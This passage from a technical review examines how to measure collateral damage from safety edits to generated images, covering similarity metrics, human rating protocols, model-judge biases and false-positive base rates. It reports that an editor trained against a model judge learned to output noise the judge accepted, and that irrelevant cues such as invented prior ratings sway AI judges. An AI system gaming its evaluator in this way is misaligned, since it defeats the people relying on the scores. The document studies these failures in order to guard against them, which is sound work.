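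LPIPS and DreamSim are at a disadvantage in this test because their scores don't change with the aspect named in the question. The same limitation applies when an evaluator uses them to decide whether an edit preserved a face. TPIPS is better suited to such questions, but in a second test, on the outputs of 17 programs for editing and related tasks, it was still 10 points below the human figure. It also can't fully separate one aspect from the rest. When the question was only about the number of objects, it rated a pair of ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to a pair of something else.

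### Judging the size of an edit

In *UniSlider*, Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026) needed a score with meaningful units because they were building a slider that applies an edit gradually and wanted every step to look equally large. To choose a score, they took 15 scenes, gave each an instruction such as "make it winter", and produced four versions of the edit, from subtle to very strong. Fifteen annotators saw the original with two of these versions and chose the version that changed the original more.

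The 538 judgments amount to about six for each possible pair. The researchers converted them into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every edit a strength s such that

P(people choose i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))

People choose the stronger of two edits 73% of the time if the edits differ by 1 on this scale, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. The scale was then compared with the distance from the original picture as measured by each score.

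| Score | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.862 | 0.855 |
| TPIPS | 0.859 | 0.856 |
| LPIPS | about 0.83 | 0.827 |
| CLIP | 0.808 | 0.802 |
| Pixel error | 0.740 | about 0.74 |
| Colour histogram | 0.513 | about 0.51 |

For every score, the two correlations were within 0.01 of each other. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues conclude that scores that rank edits correctly also rise almost in proportion to the perceived change. DreamSim and TPIPS were effectively tied, but TPIPS has 14 billion parameters and takes far more computing power, so DreamSim is the more practical choice.

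The result supports using DreamSim to compare the size of edits, but the task was fairly easy. Annotators compared weaker and stronger versions of the same instruction, and even plain pixel error reached 0.74. The Bradley–Terry scale measures how reliably people can tell which edit is larger, which may differ from how much larger it looks. Each scene also has its own scale with its own zero, so the study can't show that a DreamSim distance of 0.3 in a street scene looks as large as 0.3 in a portrait. Evaluators assume that it does when they average distances over hundreds of pictures.

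A second study in the same paper was less favourable to DreamSim. The researchers measured how unevenly a slider spreads its changes by dividing the standard deviation of the DreamSim distances between neighbouring steps by their average. They also had 25 people compare sliders from seven methods and say which spread the change more evenly. UniSlider came first on both measures. But people ranked FlowSlider last, though it was a close second by DreamSim, and ranked Firefly Tune third, though it was last by DreamSim. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between the two rankings is only 0.21.

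Seven methods are too few for a firm conclusion, and flaws in DreamSim may not fully explain its disagreement with people. FlowSlider introduced visible artifacts, and people's answers about evenness closely followed their answers about overall quality, so they may have marked it down on evenness because its results looked bad.

An editor was instructed to inflate a ball, but an early step turned a white patch on the ball red and left the ball flat. DreamSim scored the colour change as progress towards the inflated ball because it measures how much changed, without separating the requested change from collateral damage.

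*Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (Wickrema, Leary and colleagues, 2025) tested, without human raters, whether scores fell steadily as pictures were damaged in controlled steps. On 24 images with 20 levels of blur, SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS fell steeply at the first levels and then barely moved, while DreamSim fell gradually. Part of PSNR's early drop comes from its logarithmic scale. A score that has levelled off can't distinguish moderate from severe damage.

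They also cropped up to 10 pixels from each edge of about 2,000 pictures, a change that people hardly notice. SSIM and PSNR fell sharply after only a few pixels, and DreamSim changed least. These tests use the level of corruption as a substitute for human judgment, which doesn't always work. For example, there was little visible difference between one level of fog and the next.

### Judging the quality of an edit

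In their survey of image editing, Zang and colleagues reach a much less favourable conclusion than the UniSlider study. They report that similarity scores based on pixels or learned features often fail to match human judgments of an edit's quality and success. They rely on two earlier benchmarks, AnyEdit and ImgEdit, and give no correlations, so the size of the disagreement is unclear.

The two conclusions are compatible because they answer different questions. Suppose three editors are given the picture of a nude woman beside a clothed man. The first changes nothing, the second clothes the woman, and the third clothes her but also gives the man a different face. A perfect measure of change would rank the three results in that order, from closest to the original to furthest from it, but almost anyone would prefer the second.

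Even though that measure captures the amount of change perfectly, its correlation with people's rankings depends on which failure they mind more. If they think the remaining nudity is worse than the altered man, they rank the pictures, from best to worst, second, third, first, and the rank correlation is −0.5. If they think the altered man is worse, they rank them second, first, third, and the correlation is +0.5.

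Scoring only the area outside the edit region removes part of this conflict, because the first two editors then tie and the third does worse. The score would still not measure whether the woman's new clothes look natural or whether the edit followed the instruction, and people consider both when judging overall quality. To validate a score for collateral damage, an evaluator should therefore ask people only about unwanted change rather than which picture they prefer.

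### When SSIM and a model judge disagree

In *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026) changed how an image editor works and found that two measures of preservation gave different impressions of how much of the original picture was lost. An image editor normally uses the original at every step as it turns noise into the edited version. The researchers removed the original for 6 of the 50 steps and gave the editor a written description of the desired result instead, which improved the edits.

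Preservation was measured for three editors in two ways. SSIM was computed outside the edit region, and GPT-4.1, a vision-language model, scored preservation from 0 to 10. The model was instructed to penalise only changes to unrelated content that the edit didn't require.

| Editor | SSIM: original always available | SSIM: removed for six steps | Judged preservation: always available | Judged preservation: removed for six steps |
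|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX2-Klein 9B | 0.939 | 0.899 | 8.70 | 8.54 |
| FLUX2-Klein 4B | 0.805 | 0.781 | 7.65 | 7.57 |
| BAGEL | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.90 | 7.86 |

The fall in SSIM was statistically significant on all three editors, but the fall in judged preservation was not significant on any of them. For FLUX2-Klein 9B, the 95% confidence interval for the change in judged preservation ran from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.02, so the true loss could be zero or about twice the measured loss.

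The two measures disagree about which editor preserves pictures best. BAGEL has the highest SSIM in both conditions, but GPT-4.1 gave FLUX2-Klein 9B the highest scores. Neither measure has calibrated units, so we can't tell whether a drop of 0.04 in SSIM is better or worse than a drop of 0.16 on GPT-4.1's ten-point scale.

Troeshestova and colleagues think SSIM exaggerates the damage because it is oversensitive to small shifts, which an editor probably introduces when it works for a few steps without the original. This is plausible, and Wickrema and colleagues' cropping test gives it some support. An evaluator could check it by aligning the images and recomputing SSIM.

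The CLIP similarity between the whole edited picture and the original also fell on FLUX2-Klein 9B, from 0.928 to 0.922. Small shifts should have little effect on CLIP similarity, so they probably did not cause the fall. It may have happened because more edits succeeded (81.3%, up from 77.9%), and a successful edit changes the picture more than a failed one.

GPT-4.1 did give lower preservation scores when damage was heavier. When the researchers removed the original for ten steps in the second half of the process on FLUX2-Klein 4B, SSIM fell by 0.057 and the preservation score by 0.34, and both drops were significant. Across their tests on that editor, the preservation score stayed roughly level until SSIM fell to about 0.76 and then declined with it. The two measures therefore disagree about mild damage, where either SSIM is falling because of harmless shifts or GPT-4.1 is failing to detect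 real losses.

These results can't show which explanation is right, because the judge was a model. Troeshestova and colleagues say they did not test how either measure relates to human judgment. The most useful pictures to show people would be those where SSIM fell a lot but the model's score did not fall.

### Accuracy and natural appearance

Even a perfect measure of difference would sometimes favour pictures that look wrong. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved this in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* for image restoration, in which a program tries to recover an original picture from a damaged copy. In their terms, "distortion" is the average difference between restored pictures and their originals, and "perceptual quality" is how much the restored pictures, taken together, resemble natural images, whether or not they match their originals.

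The repair with the lowest average error can be easy to tell from a real image, as a single pixel shows. Suppose an object hides a pixel that is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Always filling it with mid-grey (0.5) gives a squared error of 0.25, and no other guess has a lower average error. But the real pixel is never grey, so anyone who knew this could always spot the repair. Picking black or white at random produces pixels that nobody could distinguish from real ones, but the choice is wrong half the time, so the average squared error rises to 0.5. In a full picture, averaging over the possible originals produces blur.

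The general result concerns the function

P(D) = min d(natural images, restored images), with average distortion at most D

where d measures how far apart the two collections are statistically. P(D) is the best natural appearance that any program could achieve within a distortion limit of D, and lower values are better. Blau and Michaeli proved that P(D) can only fall or stay level as the limit is relaxed. For most common choices of d the curve is also convex, so it is steepest where distortion is lowest. A program that is already very accurate may then have to give up a lot of natural appearance for a small further gain in accuracy.

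The proof works for any distortion measure, including SSIM and measures based on learned features, although the paper's experiments found a milder conflict with measures that capture meaning. It assumes that the program receives only the damaged copy. The conflict arises when that copy doesn't contain enough information to recover the original exactly. For squared error, the paper also proves that perfectly natural results never require more than twice the lowest possible error, a loss of about 3 dB in PSNR. The pixel example reaches this limit.

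They then compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs to four times their size. Among the best programs, those with lower distortion tended to produce less natural-looking images. The programs with the most natural results had nearly double the squared error of the most accurate ones. Weaker programs could still reduce distortion and produce more natural images at the same time, which explains why a distortion score can match human judgment well for poor programs but stop matching it as programs improve.

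In a safety edit, unlike in restoration, the evaluator doesn't want the harmful content back. The trade-off applies most directly to whatever the harmful object was hiding, which the editor has to estimate. An editor that copies the original pixels outside the edit region avoids the trade-off there, because it loses no information. Many diffusion editors compress the whole picture first, which loses detail, so the trade-off applies outside the edit region too. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) covers later work on compression, which adds a limit on how much information the compressed version can hold.

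When two such editors differ by less than 3 dB in background PSNR, the one with the lower score may have restored realistic texture where the other left a blur. Blau and Michaeli recommend reporting two scores, one that measures difference from the original and one that measures how natural the output looks without comparing it to the original. For collateral damage, the second can't replace the first, because a program could get a perfect score for natural appearance by returning unrelated photographs.

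### Differences between people

A single score can't agree with everyone if people disagree among themselves. In *CLPIPS*, Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) tried to bring LPIPS closer to the judgments of a particular group. Each of their 20 participants wrote ten prompts for each of ten target pictures, trying to make an image generator reproduce the target. For each target, they then ranked the ten resulting images by similarity to it.

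The rank correlation between LPIPS and these rankings was 0.432, about half the correlation in the UniSlider study. The UniSlider annotators compared stronger and weaker versions of one edit, while these participants ranked pictures from different prompts, which could differ in colour, layout, style and content at once. Someone who cares most about colour could reasonably rank them differently from someone who cares most about layout.

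Trinh and colleagues adjusted only the weights that LPIPS uses to combine the layers of its neural network, and its correlation with human judgment rose to 0.524. This suggests that LPIPS's original weights don't suit every task. They set aside 30% of the target pictures during training but say they did not directly test the new weights on unseen images, so the improvement may be smaller on other images.

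Although the paper calls CLPIPS a personalised metric, the researchers trained one version on everyone's rankings together and acknowledge that it can capture only average preferences. The design also makes it hard to measure how much people differ, because participants ranked pictures they had generated themselves instead of a shared set.

Wang and colleagues' odd-one-out data measure disagreement more directly. Two answers about the same three pictures differed about a third of the time, even when the question named the aspect to compare. Some of this comes from carelessness, and the researchers chose pictures that were neither too easy nor too hard to tell apart. Still, an average rating can hide a minority who see serious damage, so an evaluator can report the share of people who noticed a loss as well as the average score.

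### Claims that the scores can support

The following table matches common claims about an edited image to the scores that can support them.

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The pixels outside the edit region stayed the same | Pixel error or PSNR outside the region |
| One edit changed this picture more than another did | DreamSim, or LPIPS for fine texture |
| A particular feature, such as a pose or colour, changed | TPIPS with that feature named, checked against people |
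| The edited picture looks natural | Human ratings, or a quality score that doesn't use the original |
| One edit is better than another | Human comparisons |
| An edit halved the damage that people see | Human ratings of the amount of damage |

The first claim needs no human validation because it concerns pixels, not perception. A fall in SSIM is a reasonable warning sign for the background, but someone should look at the images before calling the change damage. A small fall in DreamSim similarity is weak evidence that the background survived, because Wickrema and colleagues found that DreamSim reacts less to background damage than to foreground damage.

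None of the studies that tested these similarity scores against human judgment used safety edits. Amara and colleagues' comparison of pictures from edited and unedited generators came close, but it measured which model people preferred and did not test whether a similarity score matched their judgment of individual pictures. The UniSlider study, which gives the strongest support for DreamSim, used edits that can vary in strength, such as making a scene look more wintry. Many safety edits remove an object completely or repaint a person, and the scores may agree less well with human judgment on those edits.

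## Running human ratings and model judges

To check a score for collateral damage, an evaluator needs people to judge unwanted changes separately from the edit as a whole. Human rating is slow and expensive, so evaluators often have a vision-language model rate most of the outputs. Both human and model ratings depend on what the rater sees and how the evaluator words the question.

### A protocol for human raters

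Raters should see the original and the edited output side by side, with a plain statement of what the edit should change, such as "The woman should be clothed. Everything else should stay the same." Without that statement, raters can't tell intended changes from damage.

The evaluator then asks separately about residual harm ("Is any nudity still visible?") and collateral damage ("Has anything else changed or disappeared?"). For the second question, the rater can name or mark whatever is missing. To compare two editors, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GEditBench v2*, had experts choose the better picture separately for instruction following, visual quality, preservation and overall preference. The experts could also answer "both good" or "both bad". Without these options, two editors that both ruin a bystander's face would look the same as two that both spare it.

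A short scale works for rating a single edit if each level is defined. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) used the answers "no", "slightly" and "yes" for whether a modification had affected an edit. It defined "slightly" as a change too small to affect which of two edits the rater would prefer.

Raters should not know which editor produced a picture or how it scored, and the evaluator should randomise the order of the items and the sides on which competing edits appear. Some pairs should contain no edit. In one of Huang and colleagues' rating sheets, 30 of the 180 items were placebos, which they had re-saved as image files without editing. The instructions mentioned the placebos but didn't identify them, and the rater marked none of them as changed. The share of placebos that raters mark as changed is the noise floor for their ratings.

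At least two people should rate some of the same items without discussing them. Raw agreement can look high simply because damage is rare, so the evaluator should also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 pictures as damaged, but only five of these are the same pictures. They agree on 90% of the items. Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. Huang and colleagues' two raters agreed on 98.3% of 60 shared items, with a kappa of 0.89. Both knew the study's hypothesis, which is a weakness in an otherwise careful design.

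### What an overall preference leaves out

Many studies record only which edit is judged better. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, trained an editor called ARRO to carry out instructions without changing anything else. Ten students compared its pictures with those of a version trained on a different reward. The study hid which model made each picture and randomised which side it appeared on. The students preferred ARRO in 61.0% of 600 judgments and the other version in 23.3%.

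The students judged overall editing quality, so this result doesn't directly measure how well ARRO preserves pictures. On a separate set of 600 edits, the average pixel change outside the target was only 1.7% lower with ARRO than with the other version. The students may have preferred ARRO mostly because it followed the instructions better. A separate question about preservation would have helped to settle this.

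Raters who see only the edited output can judge whether it looks natural and whether harm remains, but they can't tell what the edit removed. In ReVision's human study, for example, no rater saw both versions of a picture, so raters would have missed a bicycle that had been edited out.

Asking only about preservation is also misleading. GEditBench v2 ranked 16 editors with Elo ratings, which rise when an editor wins comparisons. GLM-Image had the highest rating for preservation (1,109) and the lowest for following instructions (787). Jiang and colleagues call this under-editing, meaning that the model preserves the picture because it hardly carries out the edit. Nano Banana Pro had almost the same preservation rating (1,108) but scored 1,126 for following instructions, so a safety team that looked only at preservation could not tell the two editors apart.

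### Judge prompts that isolate preservation

The questions need to be kept separate for a model judge too. GEditBench v2's preservation prompt gives the judge the original picture, the instruction and two edited versions. The judge must identify the area the instruction targets, ignore it, and compare everything else with the original. It checks for shifts in colour, lighting or style, for distorted, added or missing objects, and for lost texture, then picks the better version or declares a tie.

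Ignoring the target has the same drawback as masking it for a pixel score. If an edit clothes the woman but also changes her face, the model judge may treat her whole figure as the target and miss the damage. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UnicEdit-10M*, introduced a score called non-edit consistency, for which they prompt a model to look for unintended changes both inside and outside the edited object.

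The score starts at 10, and the model subtracts points for each fault. In one test, an editor that should have added a woman beside a man replaced the man instead. VIEScore, an older set of judge prompts, still gave the picture 9 out of 10 for consistency, while the new score was 7. That is better, but still generous for an edit that removed a person. The prompt subtracts 3 points for an unexpected removal and 2 for each minor change in lighting or texture, so two faint shadows would lower the score more than the man's removal. A safety team should set its own deductions or report each kind of loss separately. Ye and colleagues' prompt for instruction following also subtracts points for unrelated changes, so the two scores partly count the same damage.

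Ye and colleagues support their score with worked examples but don't report how often it agrees with people. Jiang and colleagues measured agreement on 3,506 pairs of pictures in which experts had judged one better preserved. The table shows how often each of four models, given the same prompt, chose the same picture as the experts. PVC-Judge is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that Jiang and colleagues trained for this task.

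| Judge | Agreement on all 21 kinds of edit | Agreement on removing a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.1% | 86.3% |
| PVC-Judge | 81.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.1% | 69.0% |

Random guessing between the two pictures would agree with people half the time. Removal is the task most similar to a safety edit, and all four models did worse on it than their average across the tasks.

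The test also doesn't show that the judges assessed preservation separately from overall quality. Jiang and colleagues kept a pair only if the better-preserved picture was at least as good in instruction following, visual quality and overall preference, so a judge that ignored the prompt and chose the better picture overall would have got many pairs right. The test excludes the hardest cases for a safety team, where one edit removes the harm more completely and the other preserves more of the scene.

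GEditBench v2 also found that all four models in that test agreed with people more closely when comparing two pictures than when scoring each picture alone. One of the prompts used for the single scores was Ye and colleagues' prompt. Comparisons show only which edit did less damage, so an evaluator still has to judge each edit on its own to find out what share of edits cause damage.

### How irrelevant cues move the judges

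Huang and colleagues built a benchmark called EditJudgeBias to test whether model judges respond to things unrelated to an edit's quality. They took 1,196 edits from five existing benchmarks and introduced 13 cues that should not affect the success of the requested edit. The judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus and VIEScore's prompts run on GPT-4o.

One cue swapped the order of two competing pictures. Two others changed only the prompt, by naming the model behind the edit or claiming that earlier reviewers had rated it very highly. Six changed the whole picture or added something to its frame: more saturation, more brightness, an aesthetic filter, a black border, a watermark and a band of text. The last four depended on where the edit was: a red box around it, a magnified inset, a caption describing it and an unrelated sticker placed elsewhere.

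The judges' answers also vary when nothing meaningful has changed, so Huang and colleagues measured two noise floors. They re-saved each picture without visible change and repeated the same query on 200 items. Gemini's preservation rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed by about 1.7 points on average after re-saving and by about 1.5 when the query was repeated. Kimi's changed by only 0.2 to 0.3. These changes largely cancel out over hundreds of pictures, but a one-point difference between two single Gemini ratings means very little.

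A cue counted as having an effect if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the size of the rating change was above both floors. Excluding the inset, which may have affected the edits themselves, 32 of the 55 cue-judge combinations passed this test for preservation. The table gives the range of average rating changes across the five judges.

| Cue | Instruction following | Preservation |
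|---|---|---|
| Claim of high earlier ratings | +0.24 to +0.45 | +0.21 to +0.69 |
| More saturation | −0.09 to +0.10 | −0.08 to +0.03 |
| More brightness | −0.11 to +0.08 | −0.32 to −0.09 |
| Black border | −0.26 to +0.05 | −1.06 to −0.40 |
| Band of text | −0.67 to −0.17 | −0.92 to −0.21 |
| Sticker | −1.04 to −0.63 | −1.71 to −0.45 |

The sticker covered at most 4% of the picture, yet it changed every judge's ratings more than any of the whole-image changes did. The lower preservation ratings may not reflect bias, since a sticker is a new object outside the edit region and a judge looking for collateral damage should object to it. The human check did not address this, because raters were told to consider only whether the requested edit was still intact, "even if B is covered in overlays". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some lower preservation ratings may be legitimate. The lower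 instruction-following ratings are harder to defend, since the sticker did not touch the requested edit.

The claim about earlier reviewers is clearer evidence of bias because the picture stayed the same. In comparisons, Huang and colleagues told the judges that 90% of people had preferred one of the pictures. When this invented claim favoured the picture that people had rejected, the judges' agreement with people fell by 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the judge.

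The order of the two pictures had the largest effect. Swapping them reversed up to 60.9% of a judge's decisions, while repeating the query in the same order reversed 1.0% to 10.5%. A judge can therefore give the same answer every time and still be choosing by position. A common remedy is to ask in both orders and keep only the decisions that agree. The table shows the result on pairs where people had a clear preference.

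| Judge | Pairs decided, one order | Correct | Pairs decided, both orders agree | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | 88.5% | 76.7% | 91.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7% | 87.8% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| VIEScore | 94.3% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.1% | 49.9% | 31.1% | 36.7% |

Four judges became more accurate on the pairs that remained, but the rule leaves the other pairs undecided, and these may be the close cases the evaluator most wants to settle. Qwen3.5-Plus did worse than guessing even when it gave the same verdict in both orders, so a consistent judge still needs to be checked against human ratings.

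No judge was best at everything. Gemini's ratings shifted most in response to the cues, but its choices were the most consistent when the order changed. Taking the median of all five judges did little to reduce the cues' effect, because most cues shifted their ratings in the same direction.

These biases can unintentionally distort an ordinary evaluation. If one editor returns pictures with a border or visible watermark and another doesn't, the judge may mark the first editor down for that. An evaluator might also draw a box on the picture to show the judge where the edit is, but in EditJudgeBias, a box reduced agreement with people more consistently than the three other cues tested on both benchmarks with human ratings. Describing the edited area in words is safer.

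### A calibration routine

An evaluator can test a model judge before relying on it by running it on pairs with a known right answer. The first are zero-change pairs, which consist of an original output and an identical copy, so any damage the judge reports is a false alarm.

A judge that never reports anything would pass this test, so the evaluator also needs pairs with deliberate damage, such as a blurred face, a missing bag or an illegible sign, each at several strengths. Huang and colleagues did something similar with the models they used to check their cues. GPT-4o mini passed 97.6% of the zero-change pictures and detected blurring of the edited area in 83 of 93 cases. A test with blur alone would have made it look reliable, but when Huang and colleagues fully undid the edit, it detected the change in only 3 cases, compared with 88 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

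The set should include pictures damaged beyond recognition. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained an editor only to reduce the number of unintended changes that a model judge reported. The editor learned to produce noise, for which the judge reported almost no unintended changes.

The evaluator runs a sample of comparisons in both display orders and repeats some queries unchanged. If swapping the order reverses many more decisions than repeating the query does, the judge is responding to position. Ratings of single outputs also need repeat queries, because the spread between repeats shows how large a difference must be to exceed the judge's random variation.

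Simple computer-drawn scenes are useful because the evaluator controls every object in them. Chen and colleagues used CLEVR, a collection of scenes made of plain geometric shapes. Their judge lists the unintended changes in a group of edited pictures, a language model merges duplicates, and the judge checks each picture against the merged list. In one test, each picture contained between 5 and 50 requested colour changes and no others, so the correct count of unintended changes was always zero. The judge's average count was zero at every level. EditScore, another judge, which rates consistency from 0 to 10, averaged between 8.3 and 9.2 when nothing was wrong. Its scores did not fall steadily as the number of requested changes rose, so it may score every picture slightly low, which would not affect rankings.

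In another test, Chen and colleagues made zero, one, two or three unrequested changes to each picture, with five pictures for each number. The largest pair of models they tried counted the changes correctly in 14 of the 20 pictures, and the smallest pair in 8. The largest pair still counted an average of 0.4 changes in pictures that had none. CLEVR's plain shapes are easier to judge than crowds and faces, so a model that fails on them is unsuitable as a judge, but it may still miss a changed face even if it passes.

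For this reason, people also have to rate a random sample of the real edits. Their ratings show how often the judge detects damage, h, and how often it raises a false alarm, f. The evaluator can then correct the share of edits that the judge flags:

estimated damage rate = (share flagged − f) / (h − f)

If the judge flags 17% of edits, detects 65% of real damage and has a false alarm rate of 5%, the corrected estimate of the share of edits that cause damage is (0.17 − 0.05)/(0.65 − 0.05), or 20%. The correction is unreliable if the detection and false alarm rates are close together, or if the sample contains few damaged edits. It also has to be repeated for each kind of edit and after every update to the judge.

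Changing the judge also changes the scale. Ye and colleagues had two models score the same editors using the same prompts. On edits to whole scenes, GPT-4.1 gave GPT-Image-1 an average of 8.16 for non-edit consistency, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave it 6.77. An evaluator who switched judges between two versions of an editor could mistake this gap for a loss of quality.

### Measuring damage on live users

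Companies can also measure quality by collecting ratings from people using the product. The best-known example is a test of SynthID-Text, a Google watermark that slightly changes how a language model picks its words so that software can later recognise the text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text across nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and found no statistically significant difference.

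An experiment of this size can detect very small average effects. If each group has 10 million responses and 1% of them receive a thumbs-up, a difference of 0.01 percentage points between the groups' thumbs-up rates would be statistically significant. Average effects are a suitable measure for a watermark because it affects nearly every response.

A safety edit usually affects few responses, so its damage barely changes the average rating. If it changes one response in 1,000 and cuts the thumbs-up rate on those from 1% to 0.5%, the overall rate falls by 0.0005 percentage points, far too little to detect. The company can instead run the harm detector in both groups and compare only the flagged responses. With about 10,000 flagged responses in each group, a fall from 1% to 0.5% is about four times the standard error.

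However, the group without the edit would receive the harmful content, which a company may be unwilling to allow. A watermark experiment doesn't have this problem. For safety edits, the company can instead compare two methods on flagged responses, such as the current repainting method and a new one, though this shows only which one users prefer.

Thumbs-up rates are best at detecting faults that users can see, such as blurred pictures, garbled sentences and needless refusals. They are poor at detecting hidden losses, because users normally see only the edited version. Someone who asked for a crowded street scene won't know that the edit removed a cyclist. A polite rewrite of a complaint about a broken boiler might even get more approval than the original, although it no longer mentions the boiler.

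User ratings don't record a reason. A user who wanted the forbidden content may give a thumbs-down to an edit that worked perfectly, and the few people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. A company could ask a random sample of users whether anything they requested was missing, but it would still need raters who see both the original and edited outputs to find the losses that users can't.

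## Weighing damage against harm removed

A developer choosing between two editors has to weigh the damage each one does against the harm it removes. The better choice depends partly on how often the editor will run on harmless outputs.

### How many edits fall on harmless outputs

Suppose a generator produces one million outputs, of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful. The safety system edits 90% of the harmful outputs and 2% of the harmless ones. That makes 9,000 edits to harmful outputs and 19,800 to harmless ones, so about 69% of the 28,800 edits change something that needed no change. In general,

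share of edits on harmless outputs = (1 − π)f / (πh + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of outputs that are harmful, h is the share of harmful outputs that the system edits, and f is its false positive rate. The table keeps h at 90% and f at 2%.

| Harmful share of outputs | Edits to harmful outputs, per million | Edits to harmless outputs, per million | Share of edits on harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
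| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 96% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 17% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 10,000 | 2% |

Real services differ this much. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an earlier study of CivitAI, a site for sharing image generators and pictures, where the share of images rated "not safe for work" rose from 56% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024. Not all of these images would break another company's rules, but a general-purpose assistant probably produces far fewer of them.

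The harmful share can also change which system looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images, where the same arithmetic applies. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 87% of the alerts from a combination of detectors would be false, compared with 43% for one detector alone, because the combination's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

These numbers affect which fault a developer should fix first. Suppose that one edit in ten destroys something harmless, such as a bystander's face, whether or not the output was harmful. Of one million outputs, the system would then damage 900 harmful ones and 1,980 harmless ones. Halving the false positive rate would spare 990 outputs, more than the 900 the developer would spare by perfecting every edit to a harmful output.

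The rate of damage may differ between harmful pictures and harmless ones that the detector flags by mistake. An editor that finds nothing to remove may leave the picture almost unchanged, or it may repaint something at random. Benchmarks that contain only harmful pictures, such as ReVision's, can't show which it does. An evaluator should therefore collect harmless outputs that the detector flags and score the edits to them separately.

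Some systems edit everything instead of using a detector. *DTVI* (2026) defends this approach for image generators, arguing that selective editing gives no protection when the detector misses a harmful prompt. The paper accepts that its method moderately reduces quality on harmless prompts. As with concept erasure, even a low rate of damage affects many requests when everything is edited.

*SafeRI* (2026) compares a safety module that intervenes selectively with one that is always on, using Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that accepts images. The selective module raised the model's average safety score from 86.56 to 88.88 and barely changed its general ability score (67.85 to 67.64). The always-on module raised safety to 89.41 but lowered general ability to 60.44.

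*SPOT* (2026) proves a limit on how small an edit can be. For any prompt,

fall in expected harm ≤ TV(edited model, original model)

where expected harm runs from 0 to 1, and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of pictures. If a prompt produces a harmful picture 60% of the time and the edit reduces this to 10%, the distance must be at least 0.5. For a prompt that never produces harmful pictures, the distance can be zero, so any change there is over-modification.

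### SafeEditor's false positives

Zhang and colleagues designed SafeEditor partly to reduce needless refusals. It edits a finished picture over several rounds. They compared it with two filters that check prompts (LatentGuard and GuardT2I) and two that check pictures (LLaVAGuard and ImageGuard). The table gives false positive rates on pictures that Stable Diffusion 3.5 made from three sets of prompts. I2P and SneakyPrompt contain prompts likely to produce harmful pictures, and OVERT mixes harmless and harmful prompts.

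| System | I2P | SneakyPrompt | OVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentGuard | 29.32% | 24.69% | 16.75% |
| GuardT2I | 0.78% | 1.23% | 0.83% |
| LLaVAGuard | 16.93% | 15.00% | 10.47% |
| ImageGuard | 37.67% | 30.86% | 31.42% |
| SafeEditor | 0.35% | 0.00% | 0.13% |

SafeEditor's rates are low partly because of how the researchers counted. A filter gets a false positive whenever it flags a harmless picture, but SafeEditor gets one only if it still rejects the picture after three rounds of editing. A harmless picture that it repaints and then accepts doesn't count. The comparison supports the claim that SafeEditor refuses fewer harmless pictures, but it doesn't show how many it edits, which the base-rate calculation needs. The table also leaves out how many harmful pictures each filter missed, so GuardT2I may have low rates because it flags very little.

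### SafeEditor's balance of safety and preservation

Zhang and colleagues then compared SafeEditor with two methods that intervene at the prompt, PromptGuard and SAFREE, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the prompts from I2P and SneakyPrompt.

| Method | Pictures judged safe | CLIP score | LPIPS | Intent score (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 85.26% | 33.57 | 0.5074 | 1.790 |
| PromptGuard | 96.92% | 25.06 | 0.5194 | 1.688 |
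| SAFREE | 93.84% | 32.34 | 0.5031 | 1.862 |
| SafeEditor | 94.35% | 32.55 | 0.5073 | 1.878 |

PromptGuard is the safest, but its pictures have an average CLIP score 8.5 points lower than the unedited ones. Part of this drop is intended, because the score compares each picture with a prompt that may ask for something harmful. But only 14.74% of the unedited pictures were unsafe. Even if all of those had fallen from the average score to zero, the overall average would have dropped by only about 5 points. PromptGuard must therefore also have changed many pictures that were already safe.

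SafeEditor lost only about one point on CLIP and removed about 62% of the unsafe pictures, while PromptGuard removed 79%. This is a reasonable compromise if the CLIP score captures the damage that matters, but the score often misses changes to small objects and faces.

The LPIPS column is much weaker evidence because it measures each picture's distance from a reference photograph, not from the unedited picture. Zhang and colleagues conclude from it that SafeEditor's edits are perceptually minimal, because its score almost equals the score without editing. According to their appendix, the reference images came from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. The score without editing is consistent with this, since it is 0.5074 and a picture compared with itself would score 0. A generated picture and a photograph of the same subject show different scenes, so the distance between them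 is large with or without editing.

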